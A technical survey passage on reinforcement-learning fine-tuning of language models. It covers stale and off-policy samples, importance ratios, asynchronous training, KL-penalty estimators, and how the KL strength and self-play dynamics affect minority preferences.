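When samples are very stale, many tokens have ratios outside the clipping range and contribute nothing to the policy update. According to *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026), widening the range to between 0 and 5 restored strong early learning from stale samples. But the paper traces collapses in training to tokens with a low ratio and a negative advantage. A lower limit of 0 allows updates from these tokens, which the usual limit of 0.8 blocks.

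### Ratios over a long response

The ratio for a whole response is the product of its token ratios. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the response becomes about 21,000 times more likely. In practice some token ratios are above 1 and some below, so they partly cancel, but the spread of the response ratio still grows with length.

The *effective sample size*, (sum of weights)²/(sum of squared weights), measures this damage. It is roughly the number of fresh samples that would be as informative. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio typically differs from zero by 0.02, independently of the others. For old responses of 100 tokens, the effective sample size is then 96% of the actual number of responses. It falls to 67% at 1,000 tokens and 2% at 10,000. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics, reasoning and tool use, and found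 that with stale samples a few responses dominated each update and a falling effective sample size reliably predicted the rise in variance. Their method lowers the learning rate as the effective sample size falls.

An exact correction would multiply every token's gradient by the ratio of the whole response, since earlier tokens set the token's context and later ones help to determine the reward. PPO and GRPO use only the token's own ratio. This avoids most of the variance but introduces a bias, which is small while the two policies are close. GSPO uses the geometric mean of the response's token ratios. This is also inexact, but it gives the response in the 1% example a usable ratio of 1.01 instead of 21,000.

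*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes token-level ratios as more stable than sequence-level ones, while the work on diffusion models attributes extra stability to its sequence-level weights. These statements are compatible because the product of π/μ ratios over a sequence varies more widely as π moves away from μ, whereas the diffusion weights compare the old policy with a fixed target. Lanchantin and colleagues also note that the usual justification for token ratios assumes a separate advantage for each token. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so they used GRPO only with fresh samples.

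### What fresh samples cost

In fully on-policy training, the policy generates a batch of responses, is updated once and then generates the next batch. Each update has to wait for the slowest response in the batch, and Lambert notes that one response can take much longer than the rest when models reason at length. Trainers reduce this wait by accepting samples from earlier versions of the policy.

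| Regime | Age of samples, in policy updates | Generation time |
|---|---|---|
| Fully on-policy | 0 | Training waits before every update |
| One large batch split into N mini-batches | 0 to N − 1 | One wait per N updates |
| Several passes over each batch | Grows with each pass | Fewer responses per update |
| Asynchronous | Usually 1 or more | Generation and training overlap |
| Semi-online, synchronised every s updates | 0 to s − 1 | The generator can answer all the prompts for s updates in parallel |
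| Offline | Grows throughout training | None during training |

*Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason to separate generation from training. With a 7-billion-parameter model, vLLM, a library built for generation, produced text 12 times as fast as a popular training library. Putting each library on its own processors makes use of this speed, but half the hardware is always idle if generation and training take turns. Running them simultaneously avoids the idle time, and the trainer then learns from responses that an earlier version of the policy generated.

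Generation and training can overlap without using old samples. The trainer can compute gradients for responses as they arrive and change the weights only when the whole batch is finished. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) describes a system that overlaps the two and stays strictly on-policy. *PipelineRL* (2025) instead loads new weights into the generator in the middle of a response. This keeps samples fresher on average, but one response may contain tokens from several versions of the policy.

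### Early experiments on old samples

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, made samples older in two ways. First, they generated 64 to 256 responses at a time and trained on them once, in mini-batches of 64, so the last mini-batch from a set of 256 was three updates old by the time they used it. Second, they made up to eight updates on the same responses.

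The effect of sample age depended on the task. When the reward favoured very short responses, which the starting model rarely wrote, PPO learned faster from smaller, fresher sets of samples. When it favoured responses of average length, the size of the set made almost no difference. This is consistent with staleness mattering in proportion to how much the policy has to change. On real preference data with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, REINFORCE reached a higher reward with fresher samples.

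Reusing samples did less harm than training on stale ones. On the short-response task, PPO did about as well with eight updates per sample as with one. Tajwar and colleagues credit PPO's clipping, which ignores samples whose ratios are too extreme. But PPO also clips when it trains once on a large set, where older samples did hurt performance, so clipping can't be the full explanation.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, asked whether online training does better only because it sees more varied responses. They trained a 770-million-parameter model online on four preference tasks, with a regression loss on pairs of responses, and saved every pair. Replaying the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly. When they shuffled the pairs, most of the advantage over ordinary offline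 training disappeared on three of the four tasks, although the responses and verdicts were the same. A little shuffling did no harm. A new model trained on pairs from the finished online policy barely improved on the starting model, even though those pairs were of high quality. The samples therefore need to roughly match the policy that is learning from them. Because this held with a regression loss, replacing the policy gradient doesn't by itself remove the need for fresh samples.

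### How often to synchronise

Lanchantin and colleagues varied the age of samples for DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses and does not need importance ratios. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and updated the generator every 1, 5, 10 or 100 training steps, or never. Runs on math problems used right-or-wrong rewards, and runs on chat prompts used a fixed reward model. The table gives accuracy on Math500, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, and the Arena-Hard score with GPT-4o as judge.

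| Method | Steps between synchronisations | Math500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| DPO | Never | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO | 100 | 58.9 | unstable | unstable |
| DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO | 5 | not run | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Never updating the generator was clearly worse on every test. When it was updated, the mathematics results hardly depended on the interval between updates. Lanchantin and colleagues conclude that semi-online training performs about as well as fully online training, but the chat results support this less firmly. An interval of 10 lowered the Arena-Hard score by about seven points, several times the reported uncertainty, and an interval of 100 was too unstable to use. Training with a learned reward may therefore need fresher samples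 than training with a check for correct answers, although the two sets of runs also differed in their settings.

Noukhovitch and colleagues compared methods directly by training a 410-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, generating between 1 and 64 mini-batches of samples before training on them in turn. PPO did best with fully fresh samples, almost as well with two mini-batches, and steadily worse with more. RLOO also declined, but Online DPO lost much less and was the only method to learn a reasonable amount at 64. This supports Rosset and colleagues' view that policy gradients depend more on fresh samples than regression on pairs does. Online DPO sampled two responses per prompt, while the other methods sampled one. The extra response does not explain its advantage, because a control that sampled two and imitated the better one also did badly with old samples.

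Older samples slowed PPO down without changing the trade-off between win rate and distance from the starting model. With online DPO, older samples harmed larger policies less, and a policy with 2.8 billion parameters came close to its best result even at 64 mini-batches. Noukhovitch and colleagues varied model size only with online DPO, so it is unclear whether larger models would reduce the harm as much for PPO.

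They then ran generation and training simultaneously, training on samples one update old. An 8-billion-parameter chatbot beat human-written responses 57.2% of the time whether training was synchronous or asynchronous, but the asynchronous run took 38% less time. On school mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter model, the asynchronous run took 129 minutes and reached 52.6% accuracy, while the synchronous run took 218 minutes and reached 52.2%. The paper's figure of "68% faster" compares speeds. The time saved was 41%, close to the chatbot's 38%.

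### How much staleness training tolerates

Later work reports very different limits. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that on-policy losses were stable when the generator received new weights every one to four updates. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), GRPO, GSPO and a third variant called DAPO all lost accuracy on an 8-billion-parameter model when the number of updates per batch rose from 4 to 16. *BAPO* (2025) reports that with staler samples, GRPO became less stable and clipped more tokens, and its responses lost randomness faster.

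*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* also found that 80% to 95% of tokens still counted as on-policy at 16 updates per batch. Even at these rates, a long response can be very unlikely to consist entirely of on-policy tokens. If each token independently had a 95% chance of counting as on-policy, a 100-token response would have only a 0.6% chance of being on-policy throughout.

Counting updates is also misleading, because the policy moves further per update when the learning rate is higher. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using twelve combinations of learning rate and synchronisation interval. They used only ordinary clipping to correct for staleness. The table shows the update at which the reward collapsed. The results were the same for both models.

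| Updates between synchronisations | Rate 10⁻⁶ | Rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Rate 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Rate 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Every run was stable when the interval multiplied by the learning rate was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and every run collapsed when the product was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. Doubling the interval therefore halves the largest safe learning rate, so training on older samples saves generation time but requires smaller steps.

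Among the runs that collapsed, the time of collapse depended only on the learning rate. The times in the table agree less closely than they appear to, because Song and colleagues could record a collapse only at a synchronisation, and with an interval of 32 the first possible entry is 32. Some unstable runs improved for a while before they collapsed, so a lower learning rate may only postpone a collapse. At an interval of 32, training at a rate of 10⁻⁷ collapsed after 320 updates, while training at 8 × 10⁻⁸ was still stable after about 1,400. Most configurations were run only once. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the time of collapse also depended only on the learning rate, but the model lasted twice as long at each rate.

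Corrections can extend the limits considerably. Huang and colleagues' method of adjusting the learning rate stayed stable with samples 128 updates old. Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026) note in *Prosperity Before Collapse* that existing methods degrade or collapse with very stale samples. Their own method, M2PO, matched on-policy results with samples at least 256 updates old on six models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. If Song and colleagues' boundary held for samples that old, uncorrected GRPO would need a learning rate of about 10⁻⁸ or lower. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple off-policy method equalled or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and programming with fewer samples. The Kimi-style regression covered earlier is also designed to accept old samples.

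In practice, then, policy-gradient training does not always need samples from the current policy. Uncorrected methods can use samples that are a few updates old at ordinary learning rates, and corrected methods can use samples that are a hundred or more updates old. But the evidence for the larger figures comes mostly from tasks such as mathematics, where a correct answer stays correct however much the policy changes.

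### Same weights, different probabilities

Samples can be slightly off-policy even if the trainer uses each one immediately, because the generation and training libraries do the same arithmetic in different orders and sometimes at different precision. The resulting rounding differences give the same token slightly different probabilities under the same weights.

An ordinary importance ratio can hide this difference. Many trainers recompute the old policy's probabilities with the training library, so both halves of the ratio come from the same program and the ratio starts at exactly 1. To correct the mismatch, the trainer has to record the probability that the generator used, and multiply each token's gradient by a second ratio:

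min(old policy's probability in the trainer / probability in the generator, C)

The cap C, for example 2, keeps a few extreme tokens from dominating the update but adds a small bias. The trainer can also discard responses with extreme ratios, or make the two programs compute in the same way, though this may be slower. Xu and colleagues consider importance weights and clipping only partly effective against a mismatch between sampling and training, and say that both methods complicate the code and the theory.

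The size of the error determines whether any of this is necessary. By the earlier calculation, a 10,000-token response keeps 99% of its value as a sample if rounding typically changes the logarithm of a token's probability by 0.001, but only 2% if the typical change is 0.02. *Probe the Harness* (2026), a paper on how to set up fair comparisons of training on stale data, cites two write-ups on the mismatch, one of which links it to collapses in training.

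Tang and colleagues had related problems when they replayed their saved pairs. Small discrepancies, such as the same text being split into different tokens, made the learning curves diverge drastically. After they removed these discrepancies, random rounding differences in the hardware still made the two runs diverge slowly, but the final policies performed about equally well, so divergence alone doesn't show that a run has become worse.

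### Double staleness

Win-rate rewards add a problem that a fixed reward does not have. When a batch is old, the responses come from the old policy μ, and so do the opponents that determined their scores. Importance ratios on the responses correct only the first of these. The trainer then follows the gradient of

average over y ~ π and y' ~ μ of P(y ≻ y' | x)

which is the win rate of the current policy against the old one. Tang and colleagues show that training on a fixed set of pairs leads to the same kind of goal. In theory, its optimum is the policy with the best win rate against whichever policy generated the pairs, less the usual KL penalty.

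The earlier game of rock, paper, scissors shows what can go wrong. The old policy played the three moves with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the current one uses 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The table compares the rewards and the updates they produce if each move has its own adjustable score (a logit).

| Move | Reward against old policy | Reward against current policy | Update with old opponents | Correct update |
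|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.45 | 0.35 | −0.027 | −0.045 |
| Paper | 0.65 | 0.55 | +0.055 | +0.025 |
| Scissors | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.028 | +0.020 |

Both updates average over the current policy's moves, as the importance ratios are meant to ensure, but the update with old opponents makes scissors less likely when it should make them more likely. The average reward has also risen to 0.54, so ½ is no longer the exact mean.

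Using old opponents, like any other change of opponent, can reverse the order of the rewards only where preferences do not fit a single score. It would do no harm in the case of seventy raters against thirty.

The trainer can correct for old opponents by weighting them as well:

r_π(x,y) = average over y' ~ μ of [π(y'|x)/μ(y'|x)] · P(y ≻ y' | x)

This correction needs no new judgements, because the verdict on a pair stays valid as long as the judge does not change. The practical version of Direct Nash Optimization, which Tsai and colleagues rebuilt, mixes in some pairs from earlier rounds. For rock, the opponents' weights are 0.6, 1.67 and 1, and the reward comes to 0.5 · 0.6 · ½ + 0.3 · 1.67 · 0 + 0.2 · 1 · 1 = 0.35, the correct value. But each comparison is now weighted by the product of two ratios, one for the response and one for its opponent. For independent pairs, this squares the effective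 share of samples. In the earlier calculation, 67% becomes 45% for responses of 1,000 tokens, and 2% becomes 0.03% for responses of 10,000. If the judge has changed too, the verdicts are out of date, and reweighting the responses cannot correct them.

The experiments on staleness do not show how much the age of the opponents matters. Most of them scored each response separately with a fixed reward, so there were no opponents. Tang and colleagues' judge compared pairs from the same policy, so both the responses and their opponents were stale in the shuffled data, but they did not vary the two ages independently.

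## The KL penalty: how it is estimated and what it does to minority preferences

Each sample's weight in the policy gradient contains a KL term as well as a reward. The trainer has to estimate this term from samples, and some widely used code computes its gradient incorrectly. Even with a correct gradient, the strength of the KL penalty largely determines how often the trained policy still gives an answer that only a minority prefers.

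### Destination and speed

A trainer can penalise two distances at once: from the reference policy, with weight β, and from the previous policy, with weight η. For a fixed set of win rates, the best next policy is then

π_{t+1} ∝ π_ref^(β/(β+η)) · π_t^(η/(β+η)) · exp(r_t/(β+η))

In the case of seventy raters against thirty, the win rates of a and b always differ by 0.2. Let L be the log-odds of a over b, and suppose the reference policy gives both equally often. The formula becomes

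L_{t+1} = (η · L_t + 0.2)/(β + η)

The log-odds settle at L = 0.2/β, whatever η is. With β = 0.1 and η = 0.9, each update covers a tenth of the remaining distance. Without the β penalty, each update adds 0.2/η to the log-odds, which grow without limit. At η = 1, a's share reaches 88% after ten updates and 99.995% after fifty.

β sets which policy training ends at, and η sets how fast it gets there. The β penalty keeps the policy from drifting into odd text that scores well because of the judge's errors. The η penalty keeps one noisy batch from moving the policy too far, which PPO does by clipping instead. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) uses both penalties, with the η penalty there to stabilise the preference game.

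### Three estimators

The exact divergence is a sum over all responses, so trainers estimate it from the responses they have sampled. Three estimators are common, known as k1, k2 and k3 after a blog post by John Schulman, who led the development of PPO:

k1 = log(π/π_ref)

k2 = ½ · (log(π/π_ref))²

k3 = π_ref/π − 1 + log(π/π_ref)

By definition, k1 averages to the KL divergence over the policy's responses, but it is negative for any response that has become less likely. k3 adds a term to k1 that averages to zero, so it is also unbiased, and it is never negative. k2 is never negative either, but its average only approximates the KL divergence.

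The table compares them for two responses that the reference policy gives equally often. The true divergence is 0.020 when the trained policy gives response *a* 60% of the time and 0.368 when it gives *a* 90% of the time.

| Estimator | Average at 60% | Standard deviation at 60% | Average at 90% | Standard deviation at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.020 | 0.199 | 0.368 | 0.659 |
| k2 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.285 | 0.337 |
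| k3 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.368 | 0.674 |

When the policy is close to the reference, the noise in k1 is ten times the quantity it estimates, while k2 and k3 are both accurate. When the policy gives the common response a probability of 90%, k2 is 23% too low. k3 is then no less noisy than k1, because the ratio π_ref/π is 5 for the rare response b. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, simulated policies with 100 possible responses. k3 had a smaller error than k1 overall, but k2 had a smaller error than k1 only when there were few samples, because more samples do not remove k2's bias.

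### In the reward or in the loss

Training needs the gradient of the divergence, and an accurate value does not guarantee an accurate gradient. As with the divergence from the target, a change in the parameters alters both the estimates and the mix of responses, so for any unbiased estimator k the gradient has two parts:

∇KL = average of ∇k + average of k · ∇log π

Subtracting β · k from the reward gives only the part of the gradient with ∇log π, while adding β · k to the loss and applying automatic differentiation gives only the part with ∇k. The next table gives the average gradient for the policy at 90%, with the log-odds of a as the parameter. The correct value is 0.198.

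| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.198 | 0 |
| k2 | −0.101 | 0.198 |
| k3 | −0.202 | 0.400 |

If the KL penalty is placed in only the reward or only the loss, the correct choices are k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss. Putting k3 in both places also works, since −0.202 and 0.400 add up to 0.198. In the loss, k1 adds noise but no penalty. k3 in the loss, which GRPO made popular, gives the gradient of the forward divergence KL(π_ref ‖ π). This penalty has its minimum in the right place, but combined with a reward it leads to a different policy than the correct penalty does.

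In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested k1 and k3 in both the reward and the loss by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics. With k1 in the loss, training was often unstable. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every β they tried. They attribute the collapse to bias and high variance, but the example suggests a more specific cause, because the gradient there has the wrong sign and the penalty pushes the policy away from the reference.

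The other two combinations were stable, and k1 in the reward scored higher than k3 in the loss. For the Qwen model at β = 0.05, its average relative advantage was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. For Llama, the advantage was 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. Some of this advantage may come from the penalty being weaker rather than correct. At the same β, the penalty from k3 in the loss is twice as strong in the example above, and Shah and colleagues found that weaker penalties gave better scores.

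Using k3 in the loss instead of the correct gradient matters less when the policy stays close to the reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with β = 0.001, and the two methods gave about the same reward at a given divergence. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, so the two policies started far apart. In this experiment, the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, but k3 in the loss made little progress.

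Code that puts the KL penalty in the loss usually computes it token by token. The resulting gradient accounts for each token's own divergence but not for the divergence that token causes later in the response, so even k2 gives only part of the full gradient. In the imitation experiment, the gradient for whole responses worked better than any token-level version, and a leave-one-out baseline improved it further.

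With stale samples, none of the combinations is exact. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies the weights that each kind of KL penalty needs to correct this. An inexact penalty can still be useful. When Shah and colleagues trained asynchronously with β = 0.005, adding either k1 to the reward or k3 to the loss stabilised runs that were unstable without a penalty.

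### A moving reference and top-k KL

*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) changes both the reference and the estimator. The reference is a moving average of the policy's weights. In the paper's best setting, the trainer updates it every ten steps, keeping 99% of the old average and adding 1% of the current weights. The estimator, top-k KL, uses the probabilities that the model computes for every possible next token. It calculates the divergence exactly over the 32 most probable tokens and draws one extra token to represent the rest of the vocabulary. With a small correction term, both the value and the gradient are unbiased for each token.

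The model is a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to answer questions with a search engine. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on seven datasets. The bonus in the last row shifts probability from the top tokens to the others.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.2 |
| With a moving reference | 34.8 |
| With a moving reference and top-k reverse KL | 36.4 |
| With a moving reference and top-k forward KL | 42.3 |
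| With a moving reference, top-k reverse KL and a bonus for less likely tokens | 42.5 |

On six mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 52.8%, up from 50.3% with GRPO. Leaving out the extra token barely changed the score in the search experiment (42.2% against 42.3%), so nearly all the benefit comes from the exact sum over the top tokens.

Both changes should reduce noise. The exact sum removes most of the randomness from sampling tokens. A reference that follows the policy stays close to it, and sampled estimators such as k3 are accurate when the two are close. However, after 500 steps the starting weights still make up 61% of the average, so in a short run this reference differs little from a fixed one.

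Zhang and Ba also conclude that reasoning models need a token-level penalty, although the sequence-level one gives the correct gradient of the usual objective. Their evidence is that WARP, an earlier method with a moving reference and a sequence-level penalty, reached only 10.6% on the search task. But WARP also differs from their method in other ways. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the sequence-level penalty did best, but they limited responses to 1,024 tokens, or 4,096 in the asynchronous runs. A penalty summed over a whole response gets noisier as responses grow, so the better choice may depend on response length.

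The drawback of a moving reference is that it no longer fixes where training ends. In the 70/30 case with β = 0.1, the policy's log-odds for a settle 2 above the reference's. Each update closes 1% of that gap by raising the reference 0.02, and the policy then rises by the same amount. After 100 updates, a's share has risen from 88% to 98%, and it continues to rise with further updates.

### How much of the minority's answer survives

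With a fixed reference policy that gives *a* and *b* equal probability, the equilibrium log-odds of *a* over *b* are 0.2/β. The trained policy therefore chooses *a* 73% of the time at β = 0.2, 88% at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.05. The share of *b*, the minority's preference, falls from 27% to 12% to 2%. The first halving of β removes about half of that share, and the second removes 85% of what is left.

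To reproduce the 70/30 split, the log-odds must equal log(7/3) ≈ 0.847, which requires β ≈ 0.236. For a majority of size m, the gap in win rates is m − ½, and the matching value is

β = (m − ½)/log(m/(1 − m))

The β that preserves a split is 0.25 for a bare majority and 0.18 for a majority of 90%, so a β a little under 0.25 roughly preserves most splits. Values used in practice are often far smaller. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues call β = 0.001 common in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025). At that value, the equilibrium odds against b are about 10⁸⁷ to 1. Training would stop long before reaching these odds, but it moves toward them.

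In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the near-total loss of minority preferences *preference collapse*. They analyse Bradley-Terry rewards, for which the matching value is β = 1. This agrees with the result for win-rate rewards, because a Bradley-Terry reward gap is the full log-odds of the raters' preference, and for small majorities a win-rate gap is about a quarter of the log-odds.

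Both values assume an even reference policy. Otherwise the equilibrium is

log-odds of a = log-odds under the reference + 0.2/β

If the reference gives answer a 90% of the time, β = 0.236 produces it 95% of the time instead of 70%. If the reference gives answer a only 10% of the time, the same β produces it 21% of the time, so the majority's answer is still rarer than b and overtakes it only when β falls below 0.091. Xiao and colleagues found that references are usually uneven. When they drew two responses to the same prompt from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, one was usually far more probable than the other, perhaps because the probability of a text shrinks with its length.

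One proposed alternative to the KL penalty is to reward entropy, the average of −log π. With β = 1 and exact rewards, this reproduces the raters' preferences. But the KL penalty also kept the model writing normal language, and a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained without it produced gibberish. The practical version therefore applies the entropy bonus only to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference policy. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the KL divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57, so most of the mismatch remained.

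Matching the split is not always desirable. If b is a factual error that 30% of raters failed to notice, a small β is better. The objective treats such errors the same as differences in taste.

### Does reverse KL cause the loss of diversity?

Many researchers attribute the loss of diversity to the direction of the KL divergence. Reverse KL averages over the policy's own responses, so it penalises a policy only slightly for ignoring some good answers, whereas forward KL penalises any answer left uncovered. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that models trained with a reverse KL penalty solved problems in a single style, while a forward penalty preserved several. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues more broadly that policy-gradient methods lose diversity because they minimise the reverse divergence to their target.

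GX-Chen and colleagues reply that at the small values of β in common use, the target distribution is usually narrow, so a training method that reaches it has optimized the objective correctly. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that under a forward KL penalty, the optimal policy also concentrates on the best response as β approaches zero. All other responses together have at most β/Δ times their total probability under the reference policy, where Δ is the smallest reward gap.

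The 70/30 case can be solved exactly for both penalties. The table gives the equilibrium share of the minority's answer with an even reference.

| β | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26.9% | 29.3% |
| 0.1 | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| 0.05 | 1.8% | 11.0% |
| 0.001 | about 10⁻⁸⁵% | 0.25% |

The minority's answer disappears as β shrinks under either penalty, so GX-Chen and colleagues are right that changing the direction of the KL does not by itself preserve diversity. But the direction makes a large difference at a fixed, small β, because the answer's share falls exponentially under reverse KL and only in proportion to β under forward KL. The share drops below 1% at β ≈ 0.044 with reverse KL and at β ≈ 0.004 with forward KL.

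The experimental results are also mixed. In *The Choice of Divergence*, models trained with no KL penalty also became less likely to solve a problem in several attempts, so the reward may cause this loss and a reverse KL penalty may only fail to prevent it. Zhang and Ba found that forward KL kept the policy more random for most of training, which agrees with the table, but reverse KL caught up in accuracy when they added a small bonus for less likely tokens. A strong penalty can also preserve diversity that the reference already has. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), a small model with β = 0.3 kept all its initial variety on a meal-planning task. On a mathematical task, the same setting cut the chance of a correct answer in eight attempts to 21%, compared with 82% for a method that replays earlier solutions.

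GX-Chen and colleagues assume in their argument that the model can represent the target. They accept that reverse KL favours a single mode when the model cannot, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to this combination of a poor fit and a reverse divergence. Neither paper's theory establishes how closely a large language model can fit such targets, which is an empirical question.

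If two responses earn the same reward, the optimal policy keeps their ratio from the reference policy at any β. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for each. In all but one run, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually the one it had originally favoured. The optimum does not explain this result unless the starting model almost never produced the other number. Sampling noise may have caused it, since a response that becomes rare by chance provides few samples that could restore it.

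Their remedy raises the rewards of good but unlikely responses until the target distribution gives every good response the same probability. On creative questions, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way gave 4.1 distinct kinds of answer with a reverse KL penalty and 4.6 with a forward one, compared with 3.9 under ordinary RLOO. In the 70/30 case, if both answers counted as good, the method would produce an even split, ignoring the size of the majority.

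A different way to change the target comes from Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*. *Sharpening* means that training concentrates probability on solutions the model already finds easily. It raises the success rate of a single attempt but often reduces the range of problems the model can solve in many attempts. The usual countermeasure is to reward pass@k, the probability that at least one of k responses is correct. Matrenok and colleagues prove that, with a reverse KL penalty, this has the same optimum as ordinary training with a different β for each prompt:

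effective β = β/(k · (1 − p)^(k−1))

Here p is the success rate of the optimal policy on that prompt. With β = 0.1, solving for p gives these results:

| Success rate before training | Optimum for one attempt | Optimum for k = 4 | Effective β for k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.96% | 60% | 0.39 |
| 90% | over 99.99% | 90.3% | 28 |

Under the ordinary objective, the policy becomes nearly certain to solve both problems. With k = 4, it hardly changes on the problem it can already solve, and training acts mostly on the hard one. Every column uses the reverse KL, so this difference comes entirely from the effective β. Matrenok and colleagues estimate the starting success rates once, before training, which lets them train on single responses instead of groups of k. They also derive a version for win rates against the fixed reference policy. In self-play the opponent changes, so a single calibration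 before training would go out of date.

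## What happens when the target moves

Cyclic preferences can move a policy away from the equilibrium even when every response and every opponent is fresh. For example, suppose a policy plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Against this policy, the three moves have win rates of 0.45, 0.65 and 0.40. With η = 0.5, one exact update, which has no sampling noise, changes the probabilities to about (0.443, 0.397, 0.160). The new policy beats the old one 52% of the time but is farther from the equilibrium, which plays each move a third of the time. The table follows the policy through further updates and gives its distance from the equilibrium as KL(equilibrium ‖ policy).

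| Updates | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.070 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.091 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| 13 | 0.87 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.76 |

After thirteen updates the policy favours rock again, far more strongly than at the start. The exact update adds r_t/η − log Z_t to each log-probability. The equilibrium mixture wins exactly half its games against any policy, so the average of r_t over its moves is ½, and the distance grows by log Z_t − 1/(2η). By the earlier formula for η log Z, this is

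KL(equilibrium ‖ π_{t+1}) − KL(equilibrium ‖ π_t) = KL(π_t ‖ π_{t+1})

The right-hand side is never negative, so every step leads outwards, and longer steps lead further out. Doubling η cuts the outward movement per step to about a quarter, but a lap then takes twice as many steps, so the movement per lap only halves. It never reaches zero, however large η is.

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) traces the problem to the assumption behind self-play that a policy which beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones. This assumption fails when preferences are cyclic.

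### Why the average settles down

The average of the first thirteen policies in this run is about (0.31, 0.30, 0.39), close to the equilibrium. Always playing paper would beat the policy reached after thirteen updates 89% of the time, but the best fixed reply to the average, always playing rock, would win only 55% of the time.

The reason is that a response can't go on winning without becoming more common, and its probability can't exceed one. After T updates, its log-probability has changed by the sum of its rewards divided by η, less the sum of the log Z terms. If the policy starts out uniform over N responses, it follows that

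win rate of any response against the average policy ≤ ½ + η · log N/T + 1/(8η)

With the best choice of η, the excess over ½ is at most √(log N/(2T)). If there are three responses, about 5,500 updates with η = 25 guarantee that no response beats the average more than 51% of the time. For the 10⁵¹ ten-token responses of the first section, the same guarantee would require about 590,000 updates.

Swamy and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for self-play, and it extends to any learning algorithm whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice. They also show that the error falls faster, roughly as 1/T, when one response beats all the others by a clear margin.

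Their experiments agree with this theory. In the test with three groups of raters and three options, described earlier, self-play found the right mixture for a range of group sizes. A second test used a simulated four-legged robot on a flat surface. The judge divided the surface into wedges and preferred each wedge to the one behind it and, within a wedge, positions farther from the centre. During training the robot's final position moved in full circles, so its positions averaged over training matched the equilibrium. This is a direct observation of cycling, but in a control task with a judge designed to produce it. None of their experiments used a language model.

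The average policy here picks one of the saved policies at random for each response. For a language model, this would require storing many models. The practical version of Swamy and colleagues' algorithm returns the policy that did best on validation data, a choice the theorem doesn't cover. Munos and colleagues instead averaged the models' weights, but this does not average their probabilities, and the two averaged models won only 46% and 49% of comparisons with plain self-play.

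### How much damping a cycle needs

For these reasons, much of the later work aims for *last-iterate convergence*, meaning that the current policy itself approaches the equilibrium. A KL penalty towards a fixed reference can achieve this by counteracting the cycle's outward push on the policy.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, work out which force wins for a cycle of three responses in which each beats the next with probability ½ + a. Their condition can be rewritten for the update with two penalties from the previous section. With fresh samples and a uniform reference, the policy settles near the equilibrium if

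β² + 2βη > a²/3

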